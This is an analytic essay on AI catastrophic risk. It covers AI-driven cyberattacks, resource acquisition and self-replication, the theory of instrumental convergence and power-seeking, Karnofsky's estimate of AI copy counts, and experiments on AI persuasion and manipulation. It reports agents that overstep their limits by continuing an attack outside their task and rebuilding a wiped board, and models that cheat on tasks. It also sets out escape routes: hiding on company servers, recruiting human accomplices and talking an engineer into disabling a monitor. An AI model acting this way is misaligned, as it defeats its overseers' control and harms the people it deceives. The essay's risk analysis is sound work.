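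An AI attacker might also keep coming back. In July, OpenAI's agents did so on a small scale, rebuilding their message board soon after the company wiped it. If attackers could return to a power company's network as fast as engineers cleaned it, restoring power might take far longer than it did in Ukraine.

NotPetya is the best guide to the scale of harm so far. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, ten times the threshold in California's law. A cyberattack has therefore already caused enough economic damage to meet that threshold, though the law also requires AI to have played a large enough part. The damage would have to be at least 20 times greater to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's older framework. NotPetya caused no confirmed deaths, and to kill thousands of people, attackers would have to do several things that they have not yet managed together.

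### Attack and defence

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI argued that advanced models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them at machine speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Defenders also have some advantages. A software company can search its own code for weaknesses before releasing the software, while an attacker may not have the code. AI developers can also give defenders their best models first.

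Hugging Face's experience supports this argument. AI helped the company notice the intruders, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken people days. But commercial models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down defenders while they are responding to an attack, unless they have arranged access in advance.

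Finding a flaw early helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. NotPetya exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix more than three months earlier. AI has added to the backlog of unfixed flaws, and open-source projects have been slow to fix those that Anthropic reported to them. Power stations and hospitals can be slower still, because they may have to stop important equipment to update it. Fixes also don't protect against stolen passwords, which NotPetya used to spread to updated computers.

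Updating quickly has its own dangers, because an operator that skips testing to beat attackers could cause the kind of failure it is trying to prevent. During a string of technology outages in November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence had blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on efforts to patch flaws found by AI. There was no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

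AI will probably help the best-prepared defenders more than it helps their attackers. A company like Google can search its code constantly and update most of its products within days. But a small water utility may have old equipment, no security team and a supplier that no longer provides updates. Better tools for finding flaws do little for that utility. It would get more protection from disconnecting its pumps from the internet and making sure its staff can run them by hand.

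## Acquiring money and computing power

Resource acquisition is gaining money, computing power, accounts or property that an AI system, or the person using it, can put to further use. For example, a system that broke into a bank's computers might use the money, or the computers themselves, to pursue another goal. Other ways to acquire resources include trading, fraud and honest work.

Computing power gets special attention because AI systems run on it. An AI system that stole a thousand servers could use them to run more copies of itself, which a human thief could not do, and the copies could earn or steal enough money to pay for more servers.

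Earning money for a user, with permission, is ordinary work. But if an agent working for a bank rents extra servers on the bank's account without telling anyone, it has acquired resources without permission, even if it uses them only for the bank's work.

Self-replication is a separate ability from acquiring money and computing power. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself, including its weights, code and the software it needs to run, on other machines without human supervision. An agent can make money without copying itself, and copying itself may not give it lasting computing power if, for example, someone switches off the new machine an hour later. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote some of the earliest work on this subject, also separates the two on his website Self-Aware Systems (2013),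 where he treats copying mainly as a form of self-protection, since losing one copy matters less if others are running elsewhere.

Power-seeking includes more than acquiring money and computing power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) counts acquiring resources, staying in operation, gathering information and becoming more intelligent as ways of gaining power.

### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

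Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to have "drives", including drives to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom developed the idea in the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, where he called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, and Bostrom claimed that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same instrumental ones. He thought "drive" was a misleading word for this. Most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want.

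The same paper defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, making an AI system smarter won't by itself give it goals that people would like.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an agent that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. The AI-assisted proof that arrived in November 2026 didn't require a planet of computers, but this hardly refutes Minsky, because his agent cared only about the proof and could take whatever it wanted.

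An AI with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

To get from these examples to a catastrophe, the argument needs several premises:

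1. Some AI systems will have goals and choose whatever actions they expect to achieve them.
2. More resources would help with almost any goal.
3. These systems will therefore try to get more resources.
4. They will try to get so much that success would permanently disempower humanity.
5. Developers won't reliably remove this tendency before they put the systems to use.
6. Some of the systems will be capable enough to succeed.

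The claim that resources are useful is the easiest part of the instrumental convergence argument to accept. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument's supporters have not established the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue resources to a catastrophic degree.

### Objections about costs and scruples

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To predict that an AI system would take over the world's resources, someone has to show that it would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

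Gallow similarly argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that acquiring resources may not be worth the time it takes. He says being a billionaire would probably help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He also imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

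A common reply is that getting resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent system than for people. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This argument is strong for scruples, since intelligence alone won't make an honest agent willing to steal, but weaker for the time required and the risk of failure, which matter for almost any goal and usually shrink as an agent becomes more capable.

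Gallow then tests the idea mathematically. He represents an agent's desires as a number for every way the world could turn out, chooses the numbers at random, and asks which options a perfectly rational agent would tend to pick. He finds that the agent generally tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources, survive, or become more intelligent.

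Having more money can give an agent more choices later, but not always. An agent that spends a year building a fortune may lose opportunities that were open only that year.

Some critics argue that people seek power because evolution favoured those who did, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that this often ignores the argument that power is useful, which doesn't depend on evolution. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution wasn't aimed at producing people who don't seek power, whereas AI developers can try to train systems that don't, and may not find it very hard.

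### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues gave the argument its best-known mathematical form. Their agent moves between a limited number of situations, called states, and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a plan that earns the highest total reward. A number between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much later rewards count toward that total, and a far-sighted agent has a γ close to 1.

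They define an agent's power in a state *s* as:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the best total reward the agent could earn starting from that state. R is the reward for being in that state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might care about. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit when the agent is very far-sighted.

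Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. If an agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power.

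The main result compares two choices, one of which leads to a larger set of options that contains a copy of the other's smaller set. If any set of rewards is rearranged among the states in every possible way, the choice leading to the larger set is optimal in at least as many arrangements as the other choice. Shutdown usually leads to a single state with no way out, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards in this sense.

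Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their conjecture isn't directly about money or computing power.

They also prove their results for optimal policies, and no real AI model finds the best possible plan. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) partly address this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown when it faces a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down. Like the original, their proof concerns only shutdown, so it doesn't show that an agent would take over data centres.

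Thorstad illustrates a more basic objection with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so by the same mathematics most agents would choose to go there. If they would, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. But a clever agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

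This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast, because the answer depends on how they divide the world into states. Thorstad adds that an agent acts only on the values it has. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many agents with rearranged values would refuse. Training also doesn't assign values at random.

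Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He studies agents that face a series of choices and chance events, and proves that, on some definitions of power, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. But he also proves that no definition can rank every pair of options this way.

His proof uses an example with ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it choose a favourite, which then has a 25% chance of happening, while each of the rest has about 8%. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the rest should take the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, because the first would give it only an 11% chance of success. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants.

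The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In Tarsney's model, absolute power is at least as good as any alternative for every agent, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of systems with a good chance of total control than of systems in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people have rivals.

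Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. If everyone in a group would happily go along with anyone's choice of pizza, each person has complete power over the order. Servers are harder to share in this way, because a server running an extra copy of an AI system can't do its owner's work at the same time.

These objections weaken the claim that disaster is the default result of building very capable AI, but they don't rule out many smaller harms. An AI system with no goal of controlling humanity can still take over a company's servers if its goal of acquiring them is slightly stronger than its tendency to follow the rules.

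### What trained systems do

To show that modern models understand more than the single-minded agents in the thought experiments, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is good evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence about how an agent acts during a difficult task. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside its task and carried on.

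Training offers a simpler explanation than any theorem for why an AI agent might take resources. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report*, written for 80,000 Hours about METR's study of agents inside AI companies, explains that an agent might want extra computing power because developers reward models for solving problems aggressively by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task when METR made the task hard enough. An agent with that habit could also try to get around a limit on its computing power.

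Those agents fit both sides of the philosophical debate. They gathered resources, as Omohundro predicted, but their goals were nearly as modest as fetching milk, Gallow's example. They were also ordinary trained models, so a system doesn't have to be an ideal reasoner to start gathering resources.

According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute's measure of models' ability to self-replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But the institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations. Models have tried to copy themselves in other controlled tests, though usually because something specific in the situation prompted them.

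The study's main finding is that language models can now hack and replicate without help. According to the study, people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents on purpose. This could happen even with models that have no tendency to copy themselves, because a person can instruct them to do it.

Testers have started to check whether AI agents copy themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies mainly examined whether agents could replicate when directly instructed to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two more natural situations. In one, an agent has to keep a busy service running by spreading the work across machines, so copying itself might look like part of the job. In the other, an automated process regularly shuts down services to save resources,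 which gives the agent a reason to protect itself.

Such tests are useful because an agent might copy itself for ordinary reasons. A company that asked its agent to keep a website online could end up paying for dozens of copies it didn't know about.

### Karnofsky's calculation

If an AI system gained control of a large amount of computing power, the number of copies it could run would matter a great deal. Holden Karnofsky estimated this number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could threaten civilisation if there were enough of them.

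Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky considered a human-level system, meaning one that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second.

Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore supply enough operations to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

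Karnofsky estimated that this number was over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected it to grow as the copies earned money to rent more hardware and found ways to use hardware more efficiently.

The number of copies depends almost entirely on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run it. If training took a tenth as much, or running took ten times as much, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky took his figures from the range in an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. His figure for running the AI was about a tenth of her central estimate, which made the number of copies larger. He argued that his answer was still low overall, because her central assumptions had human-level AI arriving later and needing much more training.

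He also assumed that each copy could do the work of a skilled person and that memory wouldn't run out before processing power did. Even a large population of copies would have to work together against people to defeat humanity, so he assumed they would and left the question of why they might do so for later.

### How the assumptions look in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies don't always disclose how much computing power they use, so there may have been larger runs. Karnofsky assumed a run of 10^30 operations, 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's. If each copy of an AI needed as much computing power as he assumed, the amount used to train Grok 4 could run around 160,000 copies for a year, about the workforce of one very large company. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the leading language models have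 grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest would take nearly five years to grow from Grok 4's size to 10^30 operations.

Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI has held up better. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, and 100,000 to a million tokens to do software work that takes a person an hour. These figures imply 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 operations for each second of human work. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is near the top of that range. At the low end, the computing power used to train Grok 4 would be enough to run almost six million copies.

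The same Epoch AI analysis also estimated that OpenAI's existing computers could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence range of 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how to compare a model's output with a person's. Matching tokens to the speed of human thought gave 80 million workers, while matching them to the time people need for software tasks gave 2.4 million to 24 million.

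Epoch AI counted only work that the models could already do. Seven million AI programmers that sometimes get stuck on simple problems are less useful than seven million people, and an AI system trying to survive alone would need a wide range of skills. The comparison with people is the hardest part of Karnofsky's calculation to check, because a system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

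The world's total supply of chips makes his number seem more plausible. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page in October 2026 estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. Better software is also increasing the number of agents that chips can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

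So by the end of 2027 the world may have enough hardware for a population of AI agents nearly as large as the one Karnofsky imagined, even if no single training run uses that much. But running that population would take nearly every AI chip in the world, and those chips already have owners and customers. The supply of chips also limits how fast a population could grow by earning money. However much money a group of AI systems had, it couldn't rent ten times as many chips as existed until someone built them.

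For now, the company that developed the AI systems would be running the copies in this calculation, and it could switch off all 7 million digital workers. To become independent, the systems would have to find computers that the company didn't control.

### Obstacles to independence

Most of the suitable computers belong to a few companies. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If all five agreed to cut off an escaped AI system, it would have far fewer computers to run on.

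But some of these companies rent computers to the public, so they would first have to recognise the customer. Epoch AI also found that much of the world's AI computing power is held outside the top AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The staff who know most about a dangerous model may therefore have no control over the computers it escapes to.

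Identity checks are another obstacle, since an AI system has no passport and can't legally open a bank account. Karnofsky replies that it could recruit human accomplices through persuasion, threats or a share of the profits. These accomplices could rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the authorities might see only a group of people running a trading business. Identity checks can confirm that customers are real people, but they reveal much less about who is instructing them.

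Staying hidden would also be difficult. An intruder uses electricity and processor time that somebody else pays for, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could instead stay on their own company's servers and appear to work normally while using some of the capacity for themselves. This would be a form of the rogue deployment that METR thought plausible only on a small scale.

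An escaped system would also have to earn money to keep running, and at first glance the figures suggest it could. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do debugging that takes a software engineer an hour for between $1 and $10, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. An AI system that sold its work at the engineer's price could pay for many more copies of itself.

An escaped system that sold its work would compete with legitimate firms, any of which could rent a similar model and offer the same service for less. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% every three months since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A year later, work that the system had sold for $10 might bring in less than $1. To keep its income steady, the system would have to improve about as fast as the whole industry, without a research laboratory and without revealing what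 it was.

Falling costs might help an AI by making its copies cheaper to run, so a single theft could support it for much longer. Theft and fraud also avoid competition from honest firms, though they give police and victims a reason to look for the thief.

These obstacles are much better at limiting a system's growth than at preventing its survival. A few copies on forgotten servers would need little money and might attract no attention. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each new generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available hardware, where it would be much harder to contain. But growing from a few copies to Karnofsky's 300 million would mean more bills, more accomplices and more chances of being noticed at every step.

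The highest loss-of-control level in OpenAI's May 2026 framework includes the example of acquiring resources "against active countermeasures". To meet that description, a model would have to keep gaining resources while banks, cloud companies or its own developer were trying to stop it, not just make money when nobody objects.

That is a sensible place to put the highest level, but OpenAI doesn't specify an amount of money or computing power, or a test that would show a model had reached that level. It describes its loss-of-control levels as exploratory, except for those about AI self-improvement. The wording is also a poor fit for a system that gathers money unnoticed for a year, since nobody would be taking active countermeasures against it.

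## Persuading and manipulating people

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgment, for example by exaggerating a danger. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case of manipulation. Coercion restricts the person's choices without interfering with their reasoning.

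An AI system trying to get a bank employee to approve a payment could explain why the bank owes the money, play on the employee's fear of looking incompetent, forge an invoice, or threaten to publish the employee's medical records.

### Hard cases

A true but one-sided argument is usually persuasion rather than manipulation. A defence lawyer argues one side of a case, and the jury knows it. But someone can also choose true facts to create a false belief. A company might advertise that 90% of people who took its cold remedy recovered within ten days, without mentioning that 90% of people who took nothing did too. Chatbots make such cases harder to judge, because a user who thinks a chatbot is neutral may mistake a one-sided argument for a balanced summary.

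A companion chatbot, which people use as a friend or partner, can flatter its user without manipulating them. But if it tells a lonely man that his friends will never appreciate him as it does, and he keeps paying for it as a result, it is exploiting his loneliness. Definitions of manipulation often require intent, which the chatbot may not have. A company could produce this behaviour without anyone planning it, by training the chatbot to keep people talking, and the man would be just as isolated as if someone had planned it.

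An emotional appeal can help someone think clearly. A doctor can frighten a smoker with an accurate account of lung cancer without manipulating him, because the fear fits the danger. But if the doctor lies that the next cigarette will probably kill him, that is manipulation, even if the smoker quits and lives longer. Akbulut and colleagues would say that the lie harms the smoker's ability to decide for himself, even though the outcome is good. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it would probably allow this lie.

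Threatening to expose someone is coercion. The victim may understand the situation and still give in because the alternative is worse, so being well informed or hard to fool is little protection. If the blackmailer has no damaging information, the threat is also deception.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments in which people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models, in more than 91,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. On average, their opinions moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

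Models told to use plenty of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given only the simple instruction. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with it. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the average rate.

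The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce dozens of factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

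Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the weaker version of GPT-4o. Restrictions on the leading companies' models therefore wouldn't stop a competent group from building a persuasive chatbot.

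Part of the effect lasted. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original change.

### Using personal information

In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, giving models information such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion added less than one point to the models' persuasive effect. This result is relevant to the common fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person.

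*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found a stronger effect in an experiment where 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, the odds that they agreed with it more after the debate were 82% higher than in debates between two people. Without the information, the odds were 21% higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Human debaters were not significantly more persuasive when they had the same information.

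The experiment had only 150 debates for each condition, and the plausible range for its 82% figure runs from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger sample is better evidence about the average benefit of personal information. But the benefit may depend heavily on how the information is used, as the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. It describes an experiment in which GPT-4 responded to people's own conspiracy theories and reduced their belief by about 21%, and the effect remained two months later. Knowing why someone believes a theory may be much more useful for persuading them than knowing their age.

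### Voters and candidates

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support towards the model's candidate by two or three points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

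The models had more success with people who opposed their candidate than with people who already supported that candidate. They were also much more persuasive about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect was more than ten points. Voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison favours chatbots, but the experiment measured a move of three points on a scale of support, not the share of voters who switched candidates. Someone who goes from 20 to 23 still votes the same way. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot could do in secret.

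### AI against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

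The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It might lose much of its advantage in a speech or a conversation, where nobody can make 37 factual claims so quickly.

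People were poor at noticing when the AI was wrong. Their sense that it had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

AI also had an advantage when real money was involved, at least in small amounts. In another experiment, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

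Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A chatbot may be no more persuasive than a good advertisement. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30- to 60-second campaign videos and found that their persuasive effects were almost exactly the same. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a long political conversation.

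### How often a model manipulates

Most of these experiments measured how far opinions moved, without separating manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often a model tried to manipulate people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions. The control group read one-sided information cards.

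Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only the hidden goal. These rates are uncertain because the checking model agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of deliberately difficult examples.

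Manipulating more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. For example, among people whose investment preference differed from the model's, 65% changed sides after talking to the model told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the other model and 35% after reading the cards. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, perhaps because they noticed the pressure, or because the model used these appeals on people who were already resisting.

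The topic mattered more. On health supplements, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and on one measure did worse. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries. A developer that tests a model only on British voters may therefore learn little about its effect on Indian investors.

The study can't show how much of the persuasion came from manipulation, because it compared a conversation with a set of cards. A chatbot that answered questions honestly might also have changed more minds than the cards did. The researchers also used fictional supplements and investment funds, because they could not ethically let the model cause serious harm.

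### Changing many minds

AI could cause a catastrophe by changing the opinions of a very large number of people. It might help a reckless leader win an election, or convince a country to start a war. For this to work, the AI has to persuade people, reach enough of them, and do so close enough to the decision that the effect hasn't faded. Its opponents must also fail to counteract the effect, and the resulting decision has to be disastrous.

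The experiments are mostly relevant to this version of the argument. They show that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it, and that some of the effect lasts for months. They show much less about whether it can reach enough people, because participants were usually paid for their attention.

The best evidence on reach comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject only when it fit naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

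Eight weeks of secret persuasion by chatbots moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Some participants whose chatbots had not tried to persuade them then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion moved support by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

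The secret campaign failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who did see it mentioned were not much more persuaded. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

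People also noticed, and rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did. They were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this on its customers might lose some of them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the public quickly noticed.

The tenfold difference probably exaggerates how much weaker secret persuasion is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the secret persuasion had weeks to fade. Among people whose chatbot had a natural chance to raise the subject in the last day before the survey, those who saw an argument seem to have shifted their views by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still well under half the effect of an open conversation.

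Sceptics can therefore make a strong case. The effects are small in everyday use, and the large ones fade within months and depend on people being paid to listen. Political conversations with chatbots are also rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and users asked whom to vote for in only 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. In a real campaign, people also hear from the other side, which may be using the same AI.

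A common reply is that small effects matter at a large scale. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even rare subjects come up in a huge number of conversations, and one percentage point can decide a close election. This reply works for close elections, but it doesn't show that AI could get most people in a country to support something they strongly oppose.

Another reply is that chatbots could become more persuasive as people come to trust them more. Participants had used the new chatbot for only four weeks before the secret persuasion began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years and ask it for medical or financial advice. The experiment offers only weak support for this reply. The effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot, at 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

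Rival messages may not cancel each other out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for. If both parties in an election depended on the same company's chatbot, the company could help one party by making the chatbot less willing to argue for the other.

On current evidence, AI could plausibly change the result of a close election, but reshaping a whole country's opinions within a few months would be difficult. The risk would grow if people began discussing politics with chatbots much more often.

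### Influencing a few people

An AI system might need to persuade only a few people. A bank employee can approve a payment, and an engineer at an AI company may be able to switch off a system that monitors the AI. Bostrom worried in 2014 that an AI could talk the people guarding it into letting it out. For this to work, the AI has to find someone with enough access, influence that person before anyone else intervenes, and gain something that other people can't easily take back.

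The experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could recruit an accomplice. They measure the average effect on strangers, while the AI would need to persuade only the most susceptible person. Changing someone's view of tax policy is also very different from convincing them to break the law or betray their employer. The donation experiment comes closer because people gave up real money, but nobody risked more than £1.

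Suppose an AI system asks a bank's employees, one at a time, to help it commit a crime. Each employee has a 1% chance of helping and a 5% chance of reporting it, and otherwise ignores the message. The AI has about a one in six chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports it. If only one employee in 10,000 would help, its chance falls to about one in 500. Researchers would need a very large number of people to distinguish these two cases in an experiment, and they couldn't ethically ask participants to commit a real crime.

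These numbers also suggest two defences that don't depend on recognising manipulation. A bank can raise the 5% by making strange requests easy to report, and it can require two people to approve a large payment, so that the AI has to find two accomplices.

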